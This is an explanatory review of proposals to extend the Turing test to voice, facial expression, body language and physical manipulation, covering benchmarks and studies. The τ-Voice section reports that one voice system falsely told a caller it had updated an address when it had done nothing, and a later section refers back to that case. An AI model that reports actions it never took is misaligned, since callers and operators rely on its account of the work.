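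Most of these choices helped the machines. The systems would probably have done even worse in a live call, where a judge could have noticed their delays and interrupted them. But newer systems no longer have some of these faults, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best voice systems of late 2026 would do.

Block's Dessa, a full-duplex model, learned to talk only from recordings of human conversation, without any text. In the company's demonstrations, it laughs mid-sentence and supplies a film title the other speaker has forgotten. These clips show that a machine can now do some of what Li and colleagues found missing, but they don't show how often. Croucher (2026) points out in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* that Block hand-picked the clips.

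OpenAI asked people to judge its system after conversations of five to ten minutes, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live-1 to the company's older voice mode. That shows an improvement, but a listener can prefer one voice to another while knowing that both are artificial.

The closest thing to a live spoken Turing test in late 2026 used video calls. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a test that the American company Tavus ran on its own system, Griffin-Lite. After a one-minute call, 26 of 54 people (48%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 61%) took it for a human, compared with 2.4% for its predecessor. The 48% is hard to interpret without a matching figure for real callers, since Li and colleagues' judges mistook real people for machines fairly often. The test also can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the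 face.

There seems to be no published test in which judges phone both a person and one of these newer voice models, then pick the human. Such a test would not be difficult to run, since developers can already connect GPT‑Live‑1 to phone calls, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

### Getting things done by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A language model with a synthetic voice played the caller, who might want to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. At the end of the call, the researchers checked whether the company's records were correct. Sounding like a person did not count towards success.

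Each task ran first on a clear line with an American caller, then under realistic conditions with varied accents, background noise, coughs and interruptions. Two text models did the same tasks in writing.

| System | Tasks done, clear line | Tasks done, realistic line | Turns in which it cut the caller off | Sounds it correctly ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI voice | 51% | 38% | 84% | 57% |
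| OpenAI voice | 49% | 35% | 14% | 6% |
| Google voice | 31% | 26% | 21% | 54% |
| GPT-5, text | 85% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, text | 54% | – | – | – |

The last column covers backchannels, coughs and remarks to someone else in the room. OpenAI's system always responded when it should have, but also responded to almost everything else. On average, the three systems took about a second to answer a caller or stop talking when interrupted, several times longer than the usual gap between human speakers.

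Part of the gap between voice and text arises because speech is hard for machines to understand. The systems often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and accents alone lowered the score of xAI's system on the shop tasks by 18 percentage points. But Ray and colleagues also examined tasks that text models could do but most voice systems failed, even on a clear line. They traced 34 of the 43 failed calls to the voice system, and found more errors of logic (13) than of transcription (10). In another six, the system made something up. One system told a caller it had updated an address when it had done nothing.

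Time to think probably explains much of the rest. GPT-5 reasons before it answers. GPT-4.1 replies straight away, and on a clear line the best voice system almost matched its average score. But xAI's system did much better than GPT-4.1 on the telephone company's tasks (58% against 34%) and much worse on the shop's tasks, which depend heavily on names and order numbers (48% against 76%).

*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives a clearer example because it compares two settings of the same voice model. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-Realtime-2 began to speak after 1.12 seconds and answered 71.8% of a set of spoken reasoning questions correctly. At a high setting, it began after 2.33 seconds and answered 96.6% correctly. In a Turing test, the high setting would improve the model's reasoning, but the longer delay would make it less convincing as a human.

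GPT-Live partly avoids this trade-off by talking while another model reasons. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra behind it, ranks first on a later version of Ray and colleagues' benchmark. The best voice score had already risen from 30% in August 2025 to 67% about eight months later, according to *τ-voice*, an update from Sierra, the company that created the benchmark. Scores depend on who runs the test, since BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports a top score of only 52.1% in a run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

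*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice systems in 3,825 simulated conversations and scored task success, conversational skill and sound quality separately. Five of the six settings were calls to institutions such as banks and insurers. In the sixth, the system had to guide a pedestrian through a city by voice. It had a map but no information about which way the person was facing.

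xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best, completing 49% of the tasks. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic completed about 1%, yet it scored higher on turn-taking than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which completed 40%. Nova was also the best at ignoring irrelevant sounds, something a system can manage by doing very little. Sound quality was no better a guide. GPT-Realtime-2.1 and its smaller version sounded about equally good, but the full-sized model completed more than twice as many tasks (43% against 19%).

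The systems also misheard about one in six of the names, numbers and other details that callers gave to prove their identity. People on a bad line make such mistakes too, but neither benchmark measured how often, because neither tested people on the same tasks. Both also used synthetic callers that were more patient than real ones. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems with each other than for measuring how far they fall short of a human clerk.

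### Intelligence or the channel

Developers can choose which text model handles the reasoning behind GPT-Live-1, which makes it unusually easy to see what a spoken test measures. A caller would hear much the same voice, laughter and timing with a weak model as with GPT-6 Astra, and the two versions might seem equally human in a minute of small talk. If the developer connected GPT-6 Astra to an older pipeline with a robotic voice, judges would identify it as a machine at once, even though its reasoning would be just as good.

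So a requirement to sound human mostly tests how well a machine's speech system is engineered. Li and colleagues' results show that the requirement can still make a Turing test harder, but if a machine fails because it never takes a breath, the failure is not evidence about its intelligence.

The case for testing how well a machine understands speech is better. A judge could say the sentence about the stolen code several times, stressing a different word each time, and ask what each version implies. Or the judge could say "No, go ahead, it's fine" in a resentful voice and ask whether to go ahead. Most people would handle both easily, while a system that receives only a transcript would have to guess. The witness could type its answers, so its voice would not matter. Such questions don't need a live call, and one of Metaculus's tests already allows audio files in a typed conversation.

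Live speech tests one more part of competence, thinking under time pressure while someone else is talking. Emergency call handlers and people who negotiate by phone have to do this. If AGI covers the intellectual part of such jobs, a test for it should include some live calls. The judges could score them as Ray and colleagues did, by whether the caller got the right help, so a machine that sent the ambulance to the right address would pass even if its voice was flat and synthetic.

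## Facial expressions and body language as a requirement

The video stage of Brad Templeton's test adds nonverbal behaviour (facial expression, gaze, gesture, posture and timing). A witness on a video call has to read the judge's expressions, produce fitting ones of its own, and time the exchange, for instance by nodding while the judge is still explaining something rather than two seconds later. Proposals often treat these three abilities as one.

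These abilities can exist separately. Software connected to a camera can recognise a frown without having a face, and a cartoon character can smile convincingly without perceiving anyone. As with speech, understanding the cues depends mostly on competence, producing them depends mostly on resemblance to a human, and timing them involves both.

### Reading the mind in the eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which psychologists designed for people, consists of 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes. For each one, the test-taker chooses which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared the results of 100 runs of GPT-4o with those of 17,680 people. GPT-4o averaged 90% and the people 71%. On a newer version with colour photographs of a more racially diverse group,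 GPT-4o scored 83% and 9,295 people averaged 62%.

However, GPT-4o does not seem to read eyes as people do. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) also showed the photographs upside down. People's scores on the original test fell by about 15% and GPT-4o's by more than 50%. On the newer version, GPT-4o scored below chance with upside-down faces, while people still scored above it. A general weakness with rotated images, which OpenAI acknowledges, may explain part of GPT-4o's drop. GPT-4o was also more accurate on White faces than on others, a difference the human participants did not show.

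Memorised answers can't explain all of GPT-4o's success. The original test is widely used, so its pictures and answers may well have been in the training data, but the newer version came out in April 2024, about six months after the training data ends.

Akben and colleagues also had groups of 5 to 90 members vote on each picture. Groups of people beat groups of GPT-4o runs, and mixed groups did best. People make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a vote. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to make the same mistake every time, so asking it 90 times adds little.

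Even experts disagree when the list of emotions is longer. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.20 over all 40 emotions and 0.47 over the five they agreed about most. One expert gave a portrait 7 for relief, and two others gave it 0.

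The benchmark's creators had concluded that AI models were on average no better than guessing, but one of their prompts demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face. Hallmen and colleagues tested 11 models whose weights anyone can download. When the models wrote out their ratings, their agreement with experts averaged 0.43 on the five clearest emotions, slightly below the agreement between two experts. The researchers then asked about one emotion at a time and used the probability of a "yes" answer as the rating. This raised the average to 0.55, and all 11 models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. Only one model clearly beat a stricter standard, which was how closely the average of three experts matched the fourth.

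A judge in a conversation never sees those probabilities, so they would not help a machine pass. But they show that a model may pick up more from a face than it includes in its written answers.

### Whether faces reveal emotions

The photographs in the original eyes test came from magazines, so the "correct" word is one that other people agreed on, not one the sitter reported. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three questions: what faces people make when they feel an emotion, how accurately observers infer the feeling, and how observers respond to a face whether or not the person feels the emotion. A photograph of an actor pretending to be angry can help answer only the third, because the actor may not have felt any anger.

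Posed faces are also easier to read. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* compares reading them to reading a "human emoticon", since actors exaggerate and stick to textbook expressions. In daily life, expressions are subtler, people smile just to be polite, and lighting and head angle vary. According to *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), some AI models score above 70% on the easier collections of pictures, but the best score only about 50% on the harder ones. Many of those errors are due to blurry pictures.

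Researchers also dispute whether faces reliably signal emotion. Supporters of basic emotion theory hold that people everywhere make and recognise the same expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes their best-known evidence, from Papua New Guinea. A psychologist asked members of a community without writing to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans recognised expressions that Americans had posed. This is good evidence that both groups share an idea of what a sad face looks like, but weaker evidence that sad people usually make that face.

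Sceptics point out that people seldom make the facial expression predicted for the emotion they feel. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people experiencing one of six emotions made the predicted expression about 22% of the time. A machine that recognised anger only from a scowl would therefore miss most anger. Supporters reply that people hide or control their expressions, follow local rules about displaying them, and differ in their facial muscles, so the link between emotion and expression could be real but often masked.

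*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives the supporters some evidence, though not for the simple six-emotion version. It analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, and compared them with what those people said they felt. Their faces predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of feeling. The two sets of results are compatible, because expressions can carry information about feelings across thousands of reactions and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment.

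*Expression Authenticity* notes that people are poor at telling genuine expressions from deliberate ones. It would therefore be unfair to require a machine to detect a fake smile. Test designers can avoid much of the dispute about emotions by using signals that people give on purpose. Someone who points at one of three cups knows which cup they meant, so the machine's answer can be checked.

### Following gaze and gesture in video

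Current models are much weaker at this kind of reading than their scores on photographs suggest. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 1,208 clips of young children, mostly with caregivers. Each clip lasts about 12 seconds, and the questions depend on what viewers can see, not on speech. In one clip, a child points across the dinner table at a cup and her mother reaches for it. The table compares people with the best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, on some of the multiple-choice questions.

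| Question | People | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity in the scene | 68% | 83% |
| What caused a reaction | 86% | 77% |
| What happened at a given moment | 95% | 67% |
| Whether two people were attending to the same thing | 93% | 62% |
| What followed from an action | 94% | 58% |
| All questions, including others | 88% | 76% |

The model was better than people at recognising the type of scene, but far worse at following the exchange between the people in it. Models in general tended to miss brief events, and a glance may last less than a second. Huynh and colleagues tested only small commercial models, such as GPT-5 mini (73%), so the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better.

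*GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,000 questions to test whether larger models could tell who was looking at, pointing at or reaching for what in videos of groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 50.5% correctly, GPT-5.4 43.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 37.0%. Gaze was harder than gesture, with Gemini scoring 42% on gaze questions and 68% on gesture questions. Gemini's lead may be partly an artefact, because the researchers used a Gemini model to label the gestures and write the questions. Some of the labels are also wrong or debatable, so even an attentive person might score well below 100%.

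Kim and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on similar questions and rewarded it for identifying the right people in its reasoning. Its score rose from 43.0% to 52.6%, slightly above Gemini's. This suggests part of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable training, which developers could fix.

Older models also treated meaningless gestures as meaningful. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between detecting a gesture, knowing what it can mean, and explaining what it means in a particular scene. Some of its gestures meant nothing in context, such as scratching an itchy nose. The table shows how often people and two models chose the right explanation.

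| | Meaningful gestures | Meaningless gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 76% | 86% |
| People without training | 63% | 73% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 65% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 30% |

The models interpreted meaningful gestures about as well as untrained people did. The researchers took the possible meanings from a published dictionary of body language, so these scores partly measure agreement with the dictionary's author. The results for meaningless gestures are more interesting, because a witness that asked the judge what was wrong after every scratch would soon seem strange.

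### Making a convincing face

In his World Economic Forum article *Can machines think? A new Turing Test may have the answer*, the robotics researcher Carl Strathearn describes the Multimodal Turing Test, his proposal for testing whether a humanoid robot can look and move like a person. Judges compare each of the robot's features, such as an eye or the mouth, with a human one in four stages of increasing difficulty. The robot must look real when still, move naturally, speak with realistic sound and mouth movements, and finally respond to the world with fitting emotional expressions.

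Strathearn goes feature by feature because of the "uncanny valley", people's tendency to find an almost human robot more unsettling than an obviously artificial one. If judges see only the whole robot, one badly moving eye can ruin their opinion of an excellent mouth, and the builder won't learn which part to fix.

Strathearn expects that an eye and a mouth that pass separately will also pass together, provided they look as if they belong to the same body. This is doubtful because small faults add up. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of noticing a fault in each of ten features, the judge will notice at least one fault about 40% of the time. Two good features can also be mismatched, as when the mouth smiles half a second before the eyes do. The method is more useful for building robots than for detecting intelligence, since a well-made puppet with a hidden operator could pass every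 stage.

In *Emo-H2A* (2026), a language model controls a robot's face directly and changes its expression during a sentence. Twenty people watched silent videos and chose which of seven basic expressions the robot was showing. They were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for expressions the researchers had tuned by hand. In a second task, the emotion changed partway through each sentence. On 83.5% of trials, viewers thought the changing face fitted better than a fixed expression or the same changes in a shuffled order.

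The viewers had read each sentence before they saw the video, so some may have guessed the emotion from the words. An expression can also be recognisable without being humanlike. For example, most people immediately recognise the expression in an emoticon.

On-screen avatars don't need motors or artificial skin. Tavus's video calls suggest that a generated face can be convincing in conversation, but the calls don't show how much of the effect comes from the face rather than the voice. *A study of interactive robot architecture* has the same limitation. Participants said whether they felt that a person was operating an android, but the researchers could not tell whether the android's speech or its movements had influenced them. Some experimenters have therefore run tests without words.

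### Human timing in a robot

In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) reduced nonverbal behaviour to the timing of a button press. Participants worked in pairs, in separate rooms, each beside an iCub humanoid robot. Person and robot pressed buttons in response to signals on a screen. Sometimes a program controlled the robot's presses and sometimes the other participant did, and each participant had to judge which.

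The researchers programmed the robot with slight variations on an average profile of human responses, according to *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, an account by IIT, the Italian institute where they worked. The robot's reaction times stayed within the human range but were distributed differently from people's, which usually bunch together with a long tail of slow responses.

Participants recognised when a person controlled the robot more often than chance, which is striking given that they were judging the timing of button presses. They could not tell when the program controlled it, and Ciardo and colleagues count this as passing a nonverbal Turing test. As with the typed tests, a result indistinguishable from chance is a weak pass, because participants who recognise the human better than chance and are unsure about the program may still find the human somewhat more human.

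Earlier experiments used other movements. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes robots that pointed or looked at a signal after either a fixed delay or delays taken from a real person. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, participants exchanged glances with a face on a screen, which followed their gaze to an object between zero and six times out of six. They had to decide whether a person or a computer controlled the face, although it was always a computer.

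Good timing is useful in joint work, such as carrying a table downstairs, but irregular timing may not be. A robot that always responds after exactly 300 milliseconds may be a more dependable partner than a person, yet its regularity would make it fail this kind of test.

### The React to This test

*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposed a fuller nonverbal test that replaces Turing's question with "Can machines react?" A person interacts without words for one minute with a character, either on a screen or as a robot, then says whether it was autonomous or teleoperated (controlled live by a hidden human). An AI passes if most people believe it was teleoperated.

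The researchers tested the format with 20 adults and six cartoonish characters: a human, a robot, a penguin, a fish, a banana and a toilet. Each participant stood about a metre and a half from a large television and spent a minute with each character. A camera filmed the participant, and a hidden operator watched over Zoom. Software tracked the operator's face, head and upper body and made the character move the same way.

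A person controlled all six characters, but the researchers told participants that the characters were autonomous and could not hear or understand language. The participants' task was to find out what each character could and could not do "physically, emotionally, and socially".

The recordings contain 1,169 interactions, of which participants started 1,111 and the characters 58. Participants tried many things:

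- They raised an arm or leg to see whether the character would copy them, moved from side to side to see whether it was watching, and pretended to poke it.
- They acted out emotions, often in exaggerated mime, especially for characters such as the penguin.
- They greeted it with a namaste, punched at it or fired an imaginary handgun.
- They tried to peel the banana, danced with the robot and complimented the penguin on its scarf.
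- They combined gestures into messages. One participant said "I like you" by pointing twice and making a heart with both hands.

Some of these are good tests of understanding. A shrug can mean "I don't know" or "ta-da!", and even the researchers had to look at the participant's face to tell which. To respond correctly to both, a character has to combine the shrug with the facial expression. To understand the gestures for "I like you", it has to remember the first gesture when it sees the third.

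In interviews afterwards, eight of the 20 participants said they had suspected that a person was controlling at least one character, while nine thought that all the characters were autonomous. One wouldn't give a clear answer, another's answer was lost because the video was damaged, and the published counts omit one person. Nobody suspected the banana or toilet characters. The human character was suspected most often, by four people who found it the most reactive and quick to respond.

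### When real people miss the pass mark

Under the standard that Zhang, Etesam and Lim propose for machines, a character would have needed at least 11 of the 20 participants to think a human was controlling it. The most successful one got four, so a real person reacting live to everything the participant did also fell far short of passing.

The four votes do not fairly estimate how people would score in a proper React to This test, because the researchers had told participants that no humans were involved and had asked them to explore the characters, not to look for a human operator. Eight participants became suspicious anyway. One of them, who followed virtual YouTubers (performers who appear as animated characters), guessed that spotting the operator was a hidden part of the task.

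But this is also a serious problem for the pass mark. If telling people that every character is autonomous can push a human operator down to 20%, telling them that most characters have operators might push a mediocre AI above 50%. An organiser could then change the result without changing the machine. Participants' assumptions also matter. Two thought that any interaction with a computer had to be pre-programmed, and three thought that a human operator would have done better than what they saw.

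The remedy is to include human-controlled characters in every test and compare the AI with them. Zhang, Etesam and Lim recommend using both in future experiments. Participants should know that they could get either one, and the assignment should be random. If they judged 45% of the human-controlled characters to be teleoperated, an AI that was judged teleoperated about 45% of the time would have matched people, even though it didn't convince a majority. Li and colleagues' spoken test needed the same kind of comparison.

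A comparison like this needs more than 20 people. With 20 judgments of the AI and 20 of the human operator, and both rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 31 percentage points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 10 points would take about 190 judgments of each. Organisers would also need a weak system as a baseline, like ELIZA in the typed tests, perhaps a character that replays movements from someone else's session.

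### Delay and appearance

Four participants mentioned delay when explaining their views, but they interpreted it differently. Two thought quick reactions made a character seem more intelligent. A third took short reaction times as a sign that a character was autonomous, and the fourth thought all the characters reacted after the same interval, as if they were programmed. Network problems sometimes caused pauses too long to seem like thinking.

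The equipment also put the operators at a disadvantage. Participants saw only the movements that the tracking software picked up, relayed over Zoom, whereas an AI could run on a computer in the same room and move the character directly. A fair test would measure the human operator's delays and add similar ones to the AI's responses. It might also limit the AI to movements that the software could have tracked. Otherwise, participants may tell the human and the AI apart by the quality of their connections.

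A character's appearance changes what people expect of it and therefore how they test it. Participants set the human character harder tasks than the others, which makes its four votes more impressive. They expected little of the banana and may never have looked for signs of a person in it. Jones and Bergen argue that judges in typed tests compare a witness with their own idea of a human. That comparison is difficult when the character is a toilet, because few people have an idea of how a human would play one. Organisers should therefore give the AI and the human operator the same character, and report the results for each character separately.

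Even a matched pair of cartoon characters would leave out a lot. Participants could not walk around the characters or touch them, and when someone threw a punch at the screen, the operator felt nothing and had to decide whether to pretend to have been hit.

### Cultural difference and neurodiversity

Zhang, Etesam and Lim, who ran their study at a North American university, warn that culture, age and neurodiversity (natural differences in how people's minds work, such as autism) can affect how people perceive a character. Operators vary in the same ways. The large study of facial reactions to videos found that many facial movements accompany similar feelings in Japan and the West but differ in intensity. A North American judge might therefore mistake a restrained Japanese operator for a program with a limited range of expressions. An operator who has never seen a namaste might not return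 one, and a judge could mistake that unfamiliarity for a lack of awareness.

Some autistic people avoid eye contact, or show little on their faces when they feel a great deal. People with Möbius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses the face from birth, may be unable to smile. If a test rewards typical expressions at typical moments, judges could easily mistake these people for machines and a well-designed avatar for a human. Autistic judges might also look for different signs, which would not necessarily make them worse at telling humans from machines.

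Organisers could recruit operators and judges from several cultures, include autistic people in both roles, and publish the human results for each group as well as the average. These changes would not make an expressive face a better sign of intelligence. If judges mistook autistic operators for programs more often than they judged the AI to be one, the test would be measuring how closely a witness follows one group's habits. A witness doesn't need those habits to be tested on reading body language. It could watch someone point, frown or shrug and type what it thinks they want, and the organisers could check the answer with that person.

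## Physical manipulation as a requirement

A machine that can tell which cup someone is pointing at may still be unable to pick it up. A test of manipulation (moving, joining and changing objects by hand or with a robot's gripper) can require a robot to complete a task, such as making a bed. It can also require that nobody be able to tell the robot's work from a person's, either by watching it or by looking at the bed afterwards.

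A physical test can require a robot to complete a task or to pass as human to observers. A robot that takes 40 minutes to make a bed, with long pauses, completes the task but wouldn't fool anyone watching. A teleoperated robot could fool an observer even though its own software can't make a bed. The best-known proposals differ mainly in which of these they require.

### The coffee test

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, once said in an interview that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant in a workshop on measuring progress towards AGI turned this remark into a test. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the conditions:

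- The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. It must ring or knock, explain itself to the householder and wait for an invitation to enter.
- The householder has agreed to the test, but has no connection with the robot's developers and no special knowledge of AI or robotics.
- The robot must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room.
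- The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

The robot does not have to seem human, so this is a test of competence. According to the proposal, the Turing test requires a machine to fool a judge as well as show intelligence.

The author argues that making coffee can test general intelligence, though it sounds too narrow, because the robot has to discover the problems as well as solve them. Nobody tells it in advance, for example, that the filters are behind the cereal. Engineers could program most of the skills by hand, but not the exact movements for every coffee maker in every kitchen. If they only wanted coffee, building a coffee maker into the robot would be cheaper. The economical way to pass the test is therefore to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. The author guesses that a ten-year-old could pass in most homes after practising for a week.

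This argument was stronger when the alternative to general intelligence was programming a robot by hand. Developers can now train a robot on a huge number of examples of one chore, and a company seeking publicity could train its robot to make coffee in thousands of kitchens. The robot might then pass without being able to do other chores, such as making toast. Organisers could prevent this by choosing the chore only after the robot arrives.

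### Ortiz's construction tasks

Charles Ortiz, who ran an AI laboratory at the speech recognition company Nuance, developed the "IKEA Challenge" that researchers discussed in 2015 into a fuller proposal. He published it in AI Magazine as *Why We Need a Physically Embodied Turing Test and What It Might Look Like* (2016). *Am I Human?* (Marcus, 2017) describes the proposal's two tracks.

In the construction track, a robot builds a structure from a pile of parts, using spoken, written and illustrated instructions. In the exploration track, it gets toy blocks and increasingly open requests, for example to build a wall, then a house, then a garage attached to the house. At the end of each track, the robot must explain what it did. Robots can take the test alone, in groups or with people. In an interview for Gizmodo's *8 Possible Alternatives To The Turing Test*, Ortiz added that the robot should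 also answer questions while it is building, and that a human teacher could play with it as it learns about the blocks.

The explanation is meant to show whether the robot understands its work, but a machine can talk fluently about work it hasn't done, as the voice system did when it falsely reported an address change. Judges would learn more from questions whose answers they can check, such as which panel will come loose if someone removes a particular screw.

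Ortiz thought it would be almost impossible to cheat on the test unless someone put instructions for building everything on the internet. Language models have since been trained on many instructions, but a robot still needs the physical skill to carry them out, even for a step as simple as putting a peg into a hole. Ortiz acknowledged that physical tests are slow and hard to automate. A simulation is quicker but leaves out details such as a part slipping in the robot's grip.

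*BuilderBench* (2025) is a simulated test close to Ortiz's block-building track. A robot has to build more than 42 structures it has not seen before, some of which require an understanding of balance and long-term planning. According to Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, agents based on models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash put some blocks in place but failed the hard tasks. They rarely formed new hypotheses or tried different strategies to learn more. Newer models may do better. Because no real gripper was involved, the agents' difficulty was at least partly in working out what to do.

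### Jim Fan's physical Turing test

Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chipmaker NVIDIA, described a "physical Turing test" in a May 2025 talk, published as Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025). In NVIDIA's version, a machine passes if it does a physical job "so fluidly" that people can't tell whether a robot or a human did it. A 2026 version, quoted in humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*, omits "fluidly" and requires only that you can't tell which of them did the task.

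The difference matters because fluidity concerns how the robot moves, while the shorter version could apply to the result alone. If judges see only the result, some very limited machines will pass, because few people could tell whether a clean plate was washed by a dishwasher or by hand. If judges watch the robot work, its metal fingers will identify it as a robot unless the organisers hide them, and its speed may identify it even then. A robot that folded 20 towels to exactly the same width could also fail for being too good, and would have to fold some of them badly to pass.

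This proposal is more a goal for robotics than a procedure, so anyone running it would have to add the details. One way would be to make the same mess in two identical flats, have a person tidy one and a robot the other, and ask judges to pick the person's work. As in a three-party test, a robot whose work was indistinguishable would be picked about half the time. The judges should also record whether each flat is tidy, because a robot that imitated a careless person could be picked without tidying well.

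| | Coffee test | Ortiz's construction tasks | Jim Fan's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One chore in an unfamiliar home | Building from instructions and with toy blocks | Any real-world task |
| Conversation | Robot must introduce itself and may ask questions | Robot must explain its work | Not required |
| Must the work seem human? | No | No, except in a version described below | Yes |

### What assembling a kit requires

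The stricter of Metaculus's two definitions of general AI requires a machine to assemble a model car. A similar task would be for a robot to build a flat-packed stool from a seat, four legs, a bag of screws and a sheet of drawings.

1. The robot reads the diagrams. It has to know that "×4" means repeating a step and that an enlarged circle shows a detail. It must also notice small differences, such as which way the holes face, and work out which steps depend on others.
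2. It finds the parts. The drawing shows each part alone and from a convenient angle, but the real ones lie in a heap. Two kinds of screw may differ by only a few millimetres.
3. It grasps each part in a way that suits the next movement. If it holds a leg by the end that goes into the seat, it will have to put the leg down and pick it up again.
4. It joins the parts with the right amount of force. Once a peg enters its hole, a camera can't see the tip, so the robot has to respond to how hard the wood pushes back. Too little force leaves a gap and too much splits the wood.
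5. It notices errors. A leg fitted backwards in step three may cause no trouble until step nine, when the holes don't line up.
6. It repairs them. The robot has to work out which step went wrong, undo the work back to that point without damaging anything, and continue from there.

The fourth step is difficult even with toy bricks. *The Robots Build Now, Too*, by the robotics company Generalist, describes a robot that copies small Lego structures after a person builds them in front of it. Generalist says this takes sub-millimetre precision, careful changes of grip, nudges and well-timed presses. The robot receives only camera images, with no instructions written for the particular structure. It doesn't have to read a diagram, though, because it can see the finished model.

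Noticing and repairing errors matters because small failure rates compound over many steps. If a kit has 40 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective failure rate falls to 0.1% per step and it finishes 96% of the time. A robot with an ordinary grip and good error correction can therefore complete the kit more often than a more precise robot that never checks its work.

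*Autonomous Robots 'May' Have Mastered The Assembly Of IKEA Furniture* (2018) reports that robots had slowly and carefully assembled an IKEA chair, but engineers had programmed the order of the steps. The robots showed some skill at finding, grasping and joining parts, but did not have to understand the instructions. To judge a claim that a robot "assembled furniture", one therefore needs to know which of the six steps people did for it.

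### A talking robot with a hidden operator

*AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) describes a Turing test with IVO, a two-armed robot that could talk, move around and accept a package. The language model GPT-4o-mini decided what IVO said and when it acted for 17 of the 34 participants, and a hidden person did so for the other 17.

Each participant did two tasks. In the first, they asked IVO about a fictional university building, as they might ask a concierge. In the second, they had a small package and decided whether to hand it over. They did each task twice, once with a robot that moved only its arm and once with a robot that approached them and followed their head movements. After every interaction, they said whether they thought the operator was an AI or a human, which produced 136 judgments.

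Participants were right 71 times (52%), a result indistinguishable from guessing. They took the human operator for an AI 50 times and the AI for a human 15 times. Hriscu and colleagues found this difference highly significant and concluded that people tend to mistake human operators for AI.

The table rearranges the same results by who was actually in control.

| Actual operator | Judged human | Judged AI |
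|---|---|---|
| Human | 18 (26%) | 50 (74%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 (22%) | 53 (78%) |

Participants answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time, whoever was in control. Their many mistakes about the human operators come from this general suspicion and don't mean that the operators seemed more artificial than the model. The human operators did slightly better than the AI, though the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +19 percentage points. The interval should be wider still, because each participant made four judgments and probably kept to one opinion. The AI matched the human operators, but it would have failed badly if passing had required convincing half the participants. The React to This study had the same problem with its pass mark.

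GPT-4o-mini also did well despite responding more slowly than a human operator. The researchers delayed its answers to imitate typing, adding about 19 seconds for a 60-character message. In the concierge task, an exchange with the AI averaged about 40 seconds, compared with 22 with a human operator. Participants often gave slowness as a reason for suspecting an AI, but each had met only one operator and couldn't know that a person would have been faster. A three-party version, in which each participant met both, might have exposed the model quickly.

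Hriscu and colleagues also say that invented answers clearly revealed the AI, but there is no sign of this in their results. Participants identified the AI in six of the eight interactions in which it invented an answer (75%), compared with 78% of all interactions with the AI.

The study shows very little about manipulation, because the same software moved IVO's wheels and arm in both conditions and the operator, human or AI, only triggered it. Both operators also used the same synthetic voice, so participants could tell them apart only by their words, decisions and timing. This was a sensible way to study conversation with a robot, but passing such a test does not show that a model can control an arm.

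### Videos that fool people and videos that work

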